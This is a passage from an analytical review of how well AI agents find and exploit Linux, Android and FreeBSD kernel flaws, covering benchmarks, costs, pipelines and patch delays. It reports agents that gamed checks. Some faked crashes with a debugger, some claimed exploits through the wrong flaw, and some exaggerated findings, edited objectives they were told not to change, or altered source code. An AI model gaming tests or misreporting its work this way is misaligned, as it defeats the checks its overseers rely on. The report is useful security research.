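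These rates probably understate what the models could do. Some of the kernel cases are crashes reported by syzbot, and some of those may be impossible to exploit. The two-hour limit was also short. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving new cases well after the second hour, whereas Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes.

With the defences in place, 24 of the 36 kernel exploits failed. Some of those failures may be chance, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. When K-Repro repeated its first run unchanged, the agent reproduced 45 of the original 56 flaws. The losses in ExploitGym are much larger, so the defences probably account for most of them. Some flaws may also have become unreachable without user namespaces, so that no agent could have exploited them. Wang and colleagues don't report the effects of the two defences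 separately.

These tests ran with the companies' safety filters off, under programmes for approved security research. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit. The table therefore shows what the models could do without filters, not what an ordinary customer could get from them in May 2026.

### Checking which flaw the agent used

An agent can pass a test without doing what the researchers intended. In four K-Repro cases, the agent used the debugger to alter the kernel's memory or call its functions directly, causing a crash unrelated to the flaw. The researchers counted these cases as failures and added a check for them to their scoring program.

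The problem is larger with exploits. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret in 210 of ExploitGym's 898 cases but used the assigned flaw in only 120 of them. Mythos Preview obtained it in 226 cases and used the assigned flaw in 157. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, it decided the assigned flaw was unexploitable and looked for another.

To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues had two other agents read the full record of each success and judge whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. They tested the judges on 58 records that human experts had already labelled. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts on all 58, and the Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed on 56. Where the judges disagreed in the main test, people decided. However, only the Claude judge scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and both of its errors in the trial were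 approvals of exploits that used a different flaw. The total of 157 for Mythos Preview may therefore be slightly too high.

The larger counts are arguably the better measure of danger, because an attacker would not care which flaw the agent used. They are also some evidence that the agent can discover flaws, but the evidence is weak because the targets run old software, and the models may know about flaws in it that became public later. The paper gives no separate figure for kernels.

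### Scores since May 2026

Companies have since published higher scores for ExploitGym as a whole, but not for its kernel cases separately. Those cases make up 21% of the benchmark, so a model could score 78% without breaking into any kernel.

Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI offers to verified defenders, and 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues' result for the ordinary GPT-5.5 works out at 13.4%, about half as high. OpenAI may have allowed more time or more attempts, or it may have counted successes differently. Counting every secret that GPT-5.5 obtained in Wang and colleagues' test, whichever flaw it used, would raise their figure to 23.4%. OpenAI also reports that its GPT-5.6 models did much better on ExploitGym when allowed to reason more.

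noze's *GPT-6 Astra* puts OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 at 42.4%. In November, OpenAI claimed a 51% relative improvement for GPT-6 Cyber over GPT-5.6 Cyber, a claim quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. A relative gain is a multiplier, so a model that had scored 40% would now score about 60%. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber had already outperformed GPT-5.5-Cyber. If OpenAI tested all three models in the same way, GPT-6 Cyber must score at least 1.51 × 39.5%, or roughly 60%. That would be a large advance on the results of May, but it is the developer's own figure, and how much of it comes from kernels is unclear.

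Scores on known flaws can also overstate a model's ability. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* rates ExploitBench, a test of V8 exploits, as harder than ExploitGym because more protections are on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but according to noze, it scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder. Familiarity with the old ones could also explain part of the gap, though K-Repro's comparison by date found little sign of that effect.

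### Several models and several roles

K-Repro and ExploitGym both used a single agent on each case, so neither tested cooperation directly. ExploitGym's results can still be used to estimate how many more cases would be solved by pooling different models' solutions. Mythos Preview solved 157 cases, including 91 that GPT-5.5 also solved. GPT-5.5 solved another 29, bringing the total to 186, and all the other models combined added four more. However, a second run of Mythos Preview might have added as many cases as GPT-5.5 did.

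In *PRIMSYNTH*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided the work of exploitation among three agents, which gather information about a flaw, test ideas on a running kernel and write the code. Together, the agents try to build the whole chain of steps from a memory error to root. They succeeded 72% of the time on 12 Linux flaws for which a triggering program was public, and 38% of the time on four flaws without one. Because these are different flaws, the four may also have been harder in other ways. The paper gives more prominence to rates of 82.4% and 61.3%, but those measure how many of the technical conditions for each step the generated code met, and code can meet most of them and still fail as an exploit.

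### From a published fix to control of a phone

Shehada and Qian (2026) ran the most realistic of these tests in *Aftershock*. Their agent started from a public fix, as K-Repro's did, but had to produce an Android app that takes over the phone. It received no program that triggers the flaw, and its instructions contained no advice on how to exploit flaws. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as publicly available.

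It is less certain how far an ordinary customer would get with the same model. The Hacker News cites tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced work such as developing exploit chains, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Shehada and Qian report no refusals but don't say whether OpenAI had given their account special permission.

Android is a difficult target because SELinux and a system-call filter let an ordinary app reach little of the kernel. Shehada and Qian left both in place, along with address randomisation, control-flow checks and the other protections of a production phone. To pass, the app had to start with ordinary rights, become root, stop SELinux from enforcing its policy and read a secret from a protected file.

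The agent could develop its app on a virtual phone where it had full access. It then submitted the app to an evaluator, a conventional program that installed it on a fresh virtual phone that the agent could not access, so faking a crash with a debugger would not work. The evaluator returned only a verdict and a brief reason for any failure. A separate language model later traced each successful exploit to a flaw and confirmed that every exploit used the intended one. Shehada and Qian also analysed the code of every exploit themselves.

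They began with every Linux kernel CVE published from January 2024 to September 2026 that had a fix, and narrowed the list in stages:

| Stage | Flaws left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws | 10,301 | |
| In code that an Android app might reach | 1,233 | 12.0% |
| Might corrupt or leak memory | 612 | 49.6% |
| Present and apparently reachable in an Android version | 152 | 24.8% |
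| Reproduced from an ordinary app | 38 | 25.0% |
| Exploited, with independent verification | 17 | 44.7% |

*Aftershock* first sorted the flaws with simple rules, then used a language model to review what was left. The agent became involved only after this sorting, when it tried to reproduce 152 flaws. The same agent then continued from the crash to the exploit, keeping its notes and test results, so *Aftershock* mainly tests one agent working alone.

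The agent failed to reproduce 114 flaws, mostly because of Android's restrictions rather than a lack of skill. Over 60% of these flaws required permissions that an ordinary app does not have, and roughly 20% were in features that the Android kernel leaves out. This is good evidence for keeping the attack surface small. The remaining protections were much less of a barrier, and the agent exploited nearly half of the flaws that it reproduced from an app.

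The 17 exploits amount to about one for every 600 of the 10,301 published flaws, but an attacker needs only one that works on the target. Over 33 months, they average about one new exploit every two months.

### What the exploits cost and why attempts failed

A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 agent-hours and $321 in model fees, counted from the first attempt to reproduce the flaw. The median duration is seven times ExploitGym's time limit, which is another reason to think the ExploitGym results understate what agents can do.

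The $321 leaves out failures, and an attacker cannot know in advance which flaws the agent will be able to exploit. Shehada and Qian therefore counted $1,164 for screening, $426 for flaws that the agent could not reproduce, $20,692 for flaws that it reproduced but could not exploit, and $6,488 for the successes. The total is $28,770, or $1,692 per verified exploit, and 72% of it went on failed attempts at exploitation. These figures cover running the system, not building it, and exclude the researchers' time and the computers.

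Each exploit attempt had a budget of $1,250, and 16 of the 21 failed attempts reached that limit. In 14 of those, the agent never gained root. It had often built parts of an exploit that worked only with debugging tools, and it ran out of money while trying to make them work without those tools. In the other two, it gained root on its own test machine but could not get the app through the independent check. The remaining five attempts ended when the agent concluded that the flaw could not be used to gain root. A larger budget would probably have produced more exploits, so Shehada and Qian call 17 a lower bound.

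Ten of the 38 reproduced flaws already had a public exploit before the experiment. The agent, which had no web access, exploited seven of them and ran out of money on the other three. Of those three attacks, one worked only while a debugging tool paused the kernel at the right moment, and another worked from a developer's command line but not from an app. The third took control of the phone but damaged the kernel so badly that the app could not finish.

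The agent also exploited ten of the 28 flaws for which Shehada and Qian found no earlier public exploit. For those ten, at least, it could not have been repeating a published exploit for the same flaw.

### From virtual phones to real ones

An exploit that works once may not work again, since memory layout and timing change each time the phone starts. Shehada and Qian ran each of the 17 exploits ten times on freshly started virtual phones. The median success rate was 90%, and 15 of the 17 worked at least eight times out of ten. Of the other two, one worked three times and the other once, because both depended on delicate timing. Five of the exploits had needed further work after their first success, at a total cost of $606.

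Moving an exploit to another version of the Android kernel was usually cheap. The agent succeeded in all 34 attempts, at a median cost of $12 for a newer version on the same branch and $33 for a neighbouring branch. The cost sometimes rose to several hundred dollars when a difference in the new kernel broke part of the method. Still, an attacker with one working exploit can apparently keep it working across versions for much less than it cost to develop.

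Shehada and Qian then tried nine of the exploits on real phones, a Pixel 9 and a Pixel 10 running older factory software that still contained the flaws. They tried only nine because someone had to reinstall the software by hand. In 12 of 14 trials, the agent adapted the exploit until it passed the check on the phone. Both failures involved the same flaw on the Pixel 9, where the timing differed from the virtual phone's. A trial counted as a pass if the agent eventually produced a working version, so the pass rate does not measure how reliably the exploits run on a phone.

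The attack still needs a malicious app on the phone, and the experiment doesn't measure how hard it is to get one there. The study also covers only the standard kernel that Google builds for Android devices, and leaves out the hardware drivers that each manufacturer adds.

### How long the fixes took to arrive

All 17 exploits were for n-days, so the danger outside the laboratory depends largely on how quickly phones receive the fixes. Developers first publish a fix for the main version of Linux, then copy it into the long-term versions, and Google adds it to the Android kernel from there. Phone owners get it only with a later software update.

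For the 17 exploited flaws, fixes took a median of 181 days to get from Linux to Pixel phones. That median is uncertain because it covers only eight combinations of a flaw and a phone model, six of them on the Pixel 9, and leaves out nine combinations that still had no fix when the study ended, after a median of 154 days. But all eight fixes took at least 60 days. The agent's median was 14.3 hours, so an attacker could fail many times before a fix arrived.

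Most of the delay came after Google had the fix. Fixes that reached the monthly versions of the Android kernel took a median of 21.5 days, but many versions never received them. Each phone follows a particular monthly version, and can get regular kernel updates within it while still missing a fix that Google has already made elsewhere. Four of the eight fixes that reached a Pixel phone came only because the phone moved to a different version.

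Google's monthly Android security bulletins listed only three of the 17 flaws. Shehada and Qian suggest that without such a signal, a fix waits for the next general update instead of getting priority. Publicity may help a little, though the evidence covers only eight flaws. Once Google had a fixed kernel, three well-known flaws took a median of 96 days to disappear from Pixel phones, and five others took a median of 161 days. Yet one of the 17 flaws was still open in the latest Pixel software 44 days after somebody published a working exploit for the Pixel 10 Pro.

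## AI companies' searches for unknown kernel flaws

The experiments on known flaws leave out the first half of an attacker's work, which is finding a zero-day in code that kernel developers and automatic testers have examined for years. Most of the evidence that agents can do this comes from the companies that build the models. These companies have the most capable models before anyone else and can afford to run thousands of agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both published results on kernels in 2026.

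### OpenAI's run in October 2026

The largest search took place in mid-October 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes a pipeline that finds flaws in Linux, writes exploits for them and generates patches. The pipeline used a model that OpenAI had not yet released. ITPro identifies it as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced a day later. The search targeted the latest Linux kernel on machines running the ordinary desktop version of a common distribution (a ready-to-install package of Linux and other software).

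The pipeline divided the work by purpose. Some agents selected the parts of the kernel worth examining, and others read those parts for possible flaws. A third group tried to reproduce each flaw on isolated virtual machines. Further agents assessed which flaws were exploitable by writing exploits, and the pipeline then generated patches. Finally, people reviewed the exploits, patches and severity ratings before sending anything to the Linux developers. Help Net Security and Enter.co's *OpenAI* give these figures for the run:

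| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Code selected | 5,034 targets, about 2.8 million lines (7% of the kernel) |
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents found the 2,308 candidates within 12 hours and took 30 hours to reproduce three quarters of them. That proportion is surprisingly high, since lists of suspected flaws usually contain many mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* attributes only 3% of the remaining candidates to incorrect analysis by the model. If so, the model was plainly wrong about fewer than 20 of the 2,308.

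K-Repro's agent did much worse in this respect, misunderstanding most of the flaws it failed to reproduce. OpenAI used a newer model, and its agents were testing their own ideas instead of working out someone else's flaw from a fix. But it is hard to tell why a candidate failed if nobody ever triggered it, and TechRadar doesn't say whether people or agents made that judgement, so the 3% deserves less confidence than the count of flaws the agents reproduced.

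The exploits had to work with the distribution's standard protections switched on. But an ordinary desktop typically exposes more of the kernel than a phone does, so many of the 948 flaws may be out of reach for an Android app, as were most of the flaws that *Aftershock* failed to reproduce. OpenAI's run on a hardened kernel had a much smaller budget and produced only 21 root exploits.

Shehada and Qian counted 10,301 published Linux kernel flaws over 33 months, or about 312 a month, so OpenAI's 948 equal about three months of published flaws. But most of the published flaws are ordinary bugs, whereas OpenAI says it has a program that gains root for each of its 948.

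### What the search cost

OpenAI puts the cost at $1,213,430 in API credits, which customers use to pay for its models. That is about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws, including spending on code and candidates that led nowhere, but excluding the cost of the people who built the pipeline and reviewed the results. *Aftershock* reports a higher cost of $1,692 per exploit. Its target was harder, but it started from flaws that were already public, while OpenAI's agents also had to find the flaws.

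OpenAI compares its costs with the prizes at two hacking contests, Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, which have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a Linux root exploit. At those prices, 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, though no contest would buy that many, and the prizes are high partly because such exploits used to be rare. The figure is more useful as a sign of how far the cost of one exploit may have fallen.

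An attacker would also need only one flaw. The run cost about $241 for each of its 5,034 targets and found roughly one distinct exploitable flaw for every five targets. If the flaws were spread evenly, someone with the same model and pipeline could expect to find one for about $1,200. The flaws are probably clustered, so a small search might find several or none. Still, these figures give no reason to think an attacker would need OpenAI's budget, though the model and pipeline are harder to get than the money.

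OpenAI's researchers also examined a sample of 166 exploits and found ten techniques they had not seen before. According to Help Net Security, the company showed the techniques to outside specialists in kernel exploitation, who did not know them either. This is some evidence that the agents did more than repeat published methods. OpenAI has withheld the details for safety reasons, so other specialists can't yet check whether they recognise the techniques.

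### How much came from the newer model

The report on the October run compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which developed 24 local privilege escalation exploits, according to TechRadar. The Hacker News (2026) reported the same figure in June, along with eight programs that leak the kernel's memory addresses. The number of exploits rose roughly fortyfold, from 24 to 948, in about four months.

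The two figures are not directly comparable. The October figure comes from one run with a known budget and target, while the June figure counts what Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, had helped to find by then. Linux was only one of Daybreak's targets; OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also mentions FreeBSD, web browsers and network infrastructure. TechRadar gives no budget for the earlier work, so the fortyfold increase can't be credited to the model alone.

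A run in July allows a better comparison. Enter.co reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 local privilege escalation exploits for $513,690.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-6 Cyber, October |
|---|---|---|
| Root exploits | 166 | 948 |
| Cost | $513,690 | $1,213,430 |
| Cost per exploit | $3,095 | $1,280 |

The October run cost 2.4 times as much and produced 5.7 times as many exploits. At July's cost per exploit, the October budget would have produced about 392. The older model would probably have produced fewer than that, because a search tends to find the easy flaws first and then slows down. The October kernel may also have been a harder target, if developers had fixed some of the flaws found in July.

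So the improvement is large even after allowing for the extra spending. The model may not account for all of it, because OpenAI may have improved the pipeline between the two runs, and the prices of the two models may differ. But the comparison fits Cloudflare's experience, in which Mythos Preview completed attacks that other models abandoned in the same harness.

In these accounts, 166 is both the total for July and the size of the sample with the ten unfamiliar techniques. If that sample is July's output, the older model devised those techniques.

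### What Claude Mythos Preview did in April

Anthropic had published its own kernel results six months earlier. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of searches through operating systems, browsers and other software. Anthropic's setup was simpler than OpenAI's. Copies of one agent each examined a different file, starting with the most promising files, and another copy judged whether the reported flaws were real and important.

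Mythos Preview found a number of memory errors in Linux, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. It failed to turn any of them into a remote exploit, even after several thousand scans of the code. Carlini and colleagues attribute the failure to Linux's layers of protection.

The model did write several working local privilege escalation exploits, which require existing access to the machine. A single flaw often lets an attacker do only one forbidden thing, such as reading kernel memory or writing to it, and the mitigations can make that useless by itself. In nearly a dozen cases, Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws into a working attack.

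Carlini and colleagues also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote a working exploit in more than half of its attempts on them. In ExploitGym, the same model solved only 6% of the kernel cases. The two results are compatible because ExploitGym assigned the cases and allowed two hours for each, while in Carlini and colleagues' test the model chose the flaws that looked most promising. The two exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail need an administrative permission that ordinary users don't have on most hardened machines.

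The most serious result was in FreeBSD, another open-source operating system. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in a file-sharing server that runs inside the FreeBSD kernel, and wrote an exploit for it. With this exploit, an attacker without an account can gain root access to any machine that exposes the server to the internet.

Linux and FreeBSD differed in their protections as well as their flaws. FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's position in memory. It has a check that guards the record of where a function should return to, but the way its developers had built the kernel left the affected function without one. Carlini and colleagues write that, from reading the code, they might have expected this check to stop the attack. The same model failed on Linux and succeeded on FreeBSD in the same period, so it is plausible that protections decided the outcome. However, one flaw in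 FreeBSD is a small basis for comparing the two systems.

OpenBSD, a system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network, but not control it. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

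### How much people directed the work

In the FreeBSD case, people chose the target, prepared an isolated test machine and asked the model to look for flaws and write exploits. Experts had also built the system in which the model ran. The model then searched hundreds of files and produced a working exploit after several hours, without further human help. An outside security company had shown that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

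Human involvement varied among the other results. Carlini and colleagues say that almost all the flaws Mythos Preview found required no human help after the first request. They also report, without naming the target software, that Anthropic engineers without security training asked for remote exploits in the evening and had complete ones the next morning.

Researchers played a larger part in another case. Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws in web browsers by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to make those attacks more severe. One resulting attack uses a web page that lets an attacker write to a visitor's operating-system kernel. It combines a browser exploit, an escape from the browser's sandbox and a local privilege escalation. The case shows how a local kernel flaw can become part of an attack from the internet, but it doesn't show that the agent would have assembled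 the whole chain alone.

As far as the published accounts show, OpenAI's pipeline ran with little human direction between its stages. People designed the stages and chose the kernel and test machines beforehand, then reviewed the results afterward. That review matters to a company that wants to send developers accurate reports, but an attacker could skip most of it and rely on the test machine.

### Who has checked the results

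OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting on their own models and had an interest in impressive results, which is a reason for caution. TechRadar writes that OpenAI's report reads like "guerilla marketing" for a model the company was about to announce, but that the results should not be ignored.

The companies could not simply publish the exploits, because attackers could have used them. When Anthropic published its account, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. It instead released cryptographic hashes, which work like fingerprints, of some reports and exploits. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. The hash does not prove that an exploit works, so outsiders cannot check that until Anthropic releases the document, which it promised to do within 135 days of reporting each flaw.

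OpenAI's reviewers found that 20 of the 200 root exploits the agents claimed in an early run had gained root through a different zero-day from the one assigned. These 20 are errors in a count of distinct flaws, because the assigned flaw looks exploitable when it may not be, and the flaw actually used may be counted twice. At the same error rate, about 95 of the 948 would be doubtful.

The real error is probably smaller, because after the early run OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each exploit used the right flaw. It also grouped exploits that shared a flaw, which reduced the count from 1,169 to 948. Help Net Security does not report how often the new check failed. The early error rate was already well below that of GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym, where the model obtained 90 of its 210 secrets through a flaw other than the intended one.

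Both companies also had people examine the findings. Contractors working for Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them, and a rating within one level in 98%. Those reports covered many kinds of software, so the figures for kernel flaws alone could differ. OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that security engineers review findings before maintainers receive them, in a programme it runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. Such reviews are better evidence than an agent's own report. But the reviewers work for or with the companies, and nobody independent of them appears to have published a check of the 948 exploits.

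### Flaws that other people already knew about

OpenAI's scan and manual analysis took ten days. By the end, developers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of Linux and prepared patches for 43. People were reporting and publicly discussing 299. These groups may overlap, so they include at most 403 flaws, or about 43% of the total, and at least 545 were not publicly known.

TechRadar takes these numbers to mean that not all the flaws were new. Some of the activity may have followed OpenAI's own reports, but the company also thanked other security researchers for their findings, so at least part of it was probably independent. Neither TechRadar nor Help Net Security says whether the agents could read the public discussions. If they could, some of the 299 may have been easier to find.

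Independent discovery suggests that the flaws are real, because two groups are unlikely to report the same nonexistent flaw. But if other researchers were finding many of the same flaws within days, attackers with similar models could find them too. Even after OpenAI privately reports a flaw, users remain exposed until they install the fix.

A patch in the main version of Linux is the best outside confirmation available for an individual flaw, since a maintainer has agreed that the code needed changing. It doesn't confirm that the flaw lets an attacker gain root access, because Linux developers fix many bugs without asking whether anyone could exploit them. The figure of 61 patches comes from OpenAI itself.

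### What maintainers and other users say

The Linux developers' published comments are mostly about AI reports in general. According to daily.dev's summary of a spring 2026 article, kernel maintainers had seen low-quality AI-generated reports give way to legitimate ones. By then, five flaws that Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini found with Claude Opus 4.6 had been reviewed by the maintainers and patched. Carlini still had several hundred crashes that he had not had time to check, according to InfoQ (2026). He was deliberately not sending those to the maintainers, who were already receiving more reports than before.

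On 8 November, a few days after OpenAI published its results, Linus Torvalds wrote that fixes were now coming in faster than new reports, which sounded "lovely if true". Torvalds created Linux and still decides what goes into it. ITPro connects the faster fixes with AI in general, and Torvalds did not say he had examined OpenAI's findings.

Torvalds was less pleased later that month, when a maintainer sent him a very large update to one of Linux's file systems, with bug fixes that were mostly AI-generated. According to Linux Stans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull*, he accepted it but warned that both people and AI keep adding bugs when they fix things. A flaw that stayed hidden for years is usually subtle, so its fix can easily be wrong. The messages don't name the AI tool, and nothing connects it with OpenAI. But the warning applies to any large set of generated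 patches, including OpenAI's 948, which remain proposals until maintainers have tested them.

Results on other software give some indirect support. ITPro reports that GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, has patched. Max Justicz, an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security, used the older GPT-5.6 Sol to find a severe flaw that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that the search took two hours and that the Debian Project, which maintains the affected software, issued a patch. Justicz had chosen code in which he had once found a flaw himself, and Fernholz does not say that the software is part of the kernel. Still, someone outside OpenAI found a serious flaw with a model available to the company's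 approved users, and another organisation confirmed it.

The exact total matters much less for judging whether agents can break into kernels than for estimating how many flaws are left in Linux or how much a newer model improves on an older one. Even if nine out of ten of OpenAI's exploits were invalid, about 95 would remain, and one would be enough to take over an ordinary desktop. The results would be no threat only if OpenAI's tests and its human reviewers were wrong about almost everything.

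Full access to the source code is only a partial objection, since the source of Linux is public. The makers of Windows and macOS keep much of their source code private, so access to it could be a real advantage. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview reconstructed plausible source code from compiled programs, then found local privilege escalation exploits on closed-source desktop systems and flaws that gave the researchers root on smartphones. They name no products and give no success rates, so this result is much weaker than the ones on Linux and FreeBSD.

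### Cooperation or division of labour

The October run is good evidence that a pipeline of agents can find and exploit many kernel flaws. It is less clear whether the pipeline found anything that separate agents would have missed.

Most of the work needed little communication because agents could read different parts of the kernel. The published accounts describe agents passing candidate flaws, reproductions and exploits from one stage to the next, but they don't mention conversations between agents working on the same stage.

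Dividing the work saved time, though copies of an agent working independently could have saved as much. At the median pace of *Aftershock*'s successes, a single agent would have needed more than a year and a half just to produce the 948 exploits, and Linux would have changed a great deal by then.

The separate stages also acted as filters. The reproduction stage removed 584 candidates before they reached the agents that write exploits, which are expensive to run. A single agent could apply the same filter by triggering each flaw before starting on an exploit. An independent check on which flaw an exploit uses is harder to replace, since the agents in the early run reported 20 wrong results as successes. This supports having someone or something else check the work, but it doesn't show that the other stages need separate agents.

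Anthropic's results suggest that agents may not need to cooperate to break into a kernel. In its searches, the same agent read the code, tested its suspicions and wrote the exploit, and only the final check went to another copy. One such agent evidently completed this whole sequence on a real kernel, producing the remote attack on FreeBSD. The two companies used different models, budgets and targets, so their totals can't be used to judge which arrangement is better.

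OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparison that would show whether dividing the work into roles helped its agents find more flaws. In one heading of its post, OpenAI says that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, and the comparisons reported in the press are also between models. Testing cooperation would require giving the same model the same $1.2 million and the same 5,034 targets, but having each agent work on its own target from the first reading to the finished exploit. If the agents still found about 948 flaws, the division into roles would have added little.

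The pipeline might still do better where one attack needs several flaws. Besides the root exploits, OpenAI's agents wrote 291 programs that leak information from the kernel, and an exploit can need such a leak to get past address randomisation. An isolated agent has to find both the leak and the other flaw itself, as Mythos Preview did, while an agent with access to the others' findings could combine a leak that one agent found with a flaw that another found elsewhere in the kernel. Help Net Security and TechRadar don't say whether OpenAI's agents shared leaks. If they did, the number of exploits that relied on another agent's leak would be the most direct measure of what cooperation added.

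## Case reports from researchers who worked with agents

OpenAI and Anthropic say fairly little about what people did while their agents were working, and independent researchers often say more. A good case report, meaning a researcher's own account of a search, shows where the person stepped in, what the model got wrong and what happened next. But researchers who find nothing usually don't write about it, and those who find something seldom say how many attempts came before. Case reports can therefore show that something is possible and where it got difficult, but not how often it works.

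### One model without tools

One early case does include a count. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes a 2025 experiment with OpenAI's o3. Heelan had already found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, the file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel, and wanted to know whether o3 would find it too. The model had no tools, so it was not an agent. It read the code Heelan supplied and wrote one report per run.

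Heelan first gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, chosen to include everything needed to understand the flaw. He also told it what ksmbd does and which type of flaw to look for. o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. By his figures, it reported no flaw in 66 runs and a false one in 28, but the three counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did.

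Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering all the commands that the server accepts, and it found the flaw in only one of 100 runs. This extract came to about 100,000 tokens, and the smaller one to about 27,000. Running o3 once on each of four separate pieces of the code would therefore have involved about as much reading as one run on everything, but would have had roughly an 8% chance of finding this flaw instead of 1%. The comparison is rough, because a single success is weak evidence of the true rate and Heelan knew where the flaw was when he chose the smaller extract. Still, it supports dividing code among many agents, which would not need to communicate to get this benefit.

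Among o3's reports on the larger extract, Heelan noticed one about a similar flaw that he had not known of, in the code that ends a session. Finding it required working out what happens when two connections share a session and one of them closes it. Heelan realised from the report that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate, because he had overlooked the same possibility. Some of o3's other reports contained the same mistake.

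Heelan estimated that about one report in fifty was useful. Somebody had to choose the component, select the code and know enough to recognise the useful report. He concluded that such models would make experts more productive rather than replace them. His account describes the flaw but no working exploit.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), Heelan describes challenging agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter, with modern mitigations added. QuickJS is an ordinary program, so the agents did not face the shared memory and whole-machine crashes that make kernels difficult to exploit.

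### A team of agents and Linux file sharing

The independent case closest to cooperating agents breaking into a kernel also concerns ksmbd. In April 2026, the security engineer Asim Manizada described a team of agents that organises its own search for flaws. Over several months, the agents found more than 20 flaws that received CVE numbers, according to AppSec Adventures' *Getting LLMs Drunk to Find Remote Linux Kernel OOB Writes (and More)* (2026), a summary of his post. The flaws were in about twenty pieces of software, including Docker, OpenSSL and several databases. Two were memory errors in ksmbd that an attacker can trigger over a network without logging in, provided the server has a folder open to guests.

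Some of the agents hunt for flaws, a verifier checks what they report, and a grader outside the team then judges the result. Manizada thinks only the grader must stay outside, because every leading model eventually exaggerated its findings or tried to get out of a hunt it was struggling with. Some models also edited the written objectives, which they were not supposed to change. Cloudflare had similar trouble with agents that altered source code to make their exploits work.

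Manizada's team of agents found both ksmbd flaws after a couple of days using a small open-weight model that he had modified, so the arrangement was good enough for a weak model to succeed. The team found both flaws much faster with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Manizada says the flaws were of an ordinary kind and that finding them needed only focused expert attention, which used to be scarce. The small model remained poor at multi-step reasoning, and he expects more from training models to divide up work than from people adjusting the arrangement by hand.

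This comparison changes the model and keeps the team, so it doesn't measure what the team contributed. Other discoveries in ksmbd suggest that a single agent might well have managed it. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV* records that Mythos Preview found another remote flaw there in February 2026. That flaw also needs no login, but it affects only servers set up for a special type of fast network connection. Anthropic usually had copies of one agent read separate files. A model without any tools found Heelan's remote flaw. ksmbd seems to have been a productive place to look for flaws, with or without a team of agents.

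The developer of IronCurtain, a research framework for directing agents, gives the arrangement more credit. In a post published by APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, the developer argues that the ability to find zero-days lies partly in the software that manages the models. With IronCurtain, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1 reproduced discoveries made by more advanced models and also found new flaws. The new flaws are better evidence, since anyone reproducing a published discovery already knows there is something to find. Neither the new flaws nor Manizada's results establish how much several agents add to one agent with good instructions and tests.

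Manizada had no remote exploit for either ksmbd flaw. One of them corrupted neighbouring kernel memory in his laboratory, and he thought a crude exploit might be possible with enough computing and with modern protections turned off. Mythos Preview likewise could not turn remote flaws in Linux into remote control.

Manizada later found a bug that does give root access, but only to someone who already has access to the machine. *CIFSwitch, a Linux Root Bug Hidden in Plain Sight for 19 Years* (Paganini, 2026) describes it as a logic error that affects several common distributions, including Linux Mint and Rocky Linux. Manizada built a system that maps objects in the kernel and the relations between them, then had models search the map for places where one component wrongly trusts another. Such errors are hard to find by reading one file at a time. His main contribution was deciding, before the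 search began, what sort of mistake to look for and how to present the kernel to the models.

### Two days at one obstacle

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, October 2026) describes a wider search by researchers at Arizona State University. The tools in the title are conventional ones. The paper argues for using agents with them, but it also contains the most detailed argument for keeping human experts involved.

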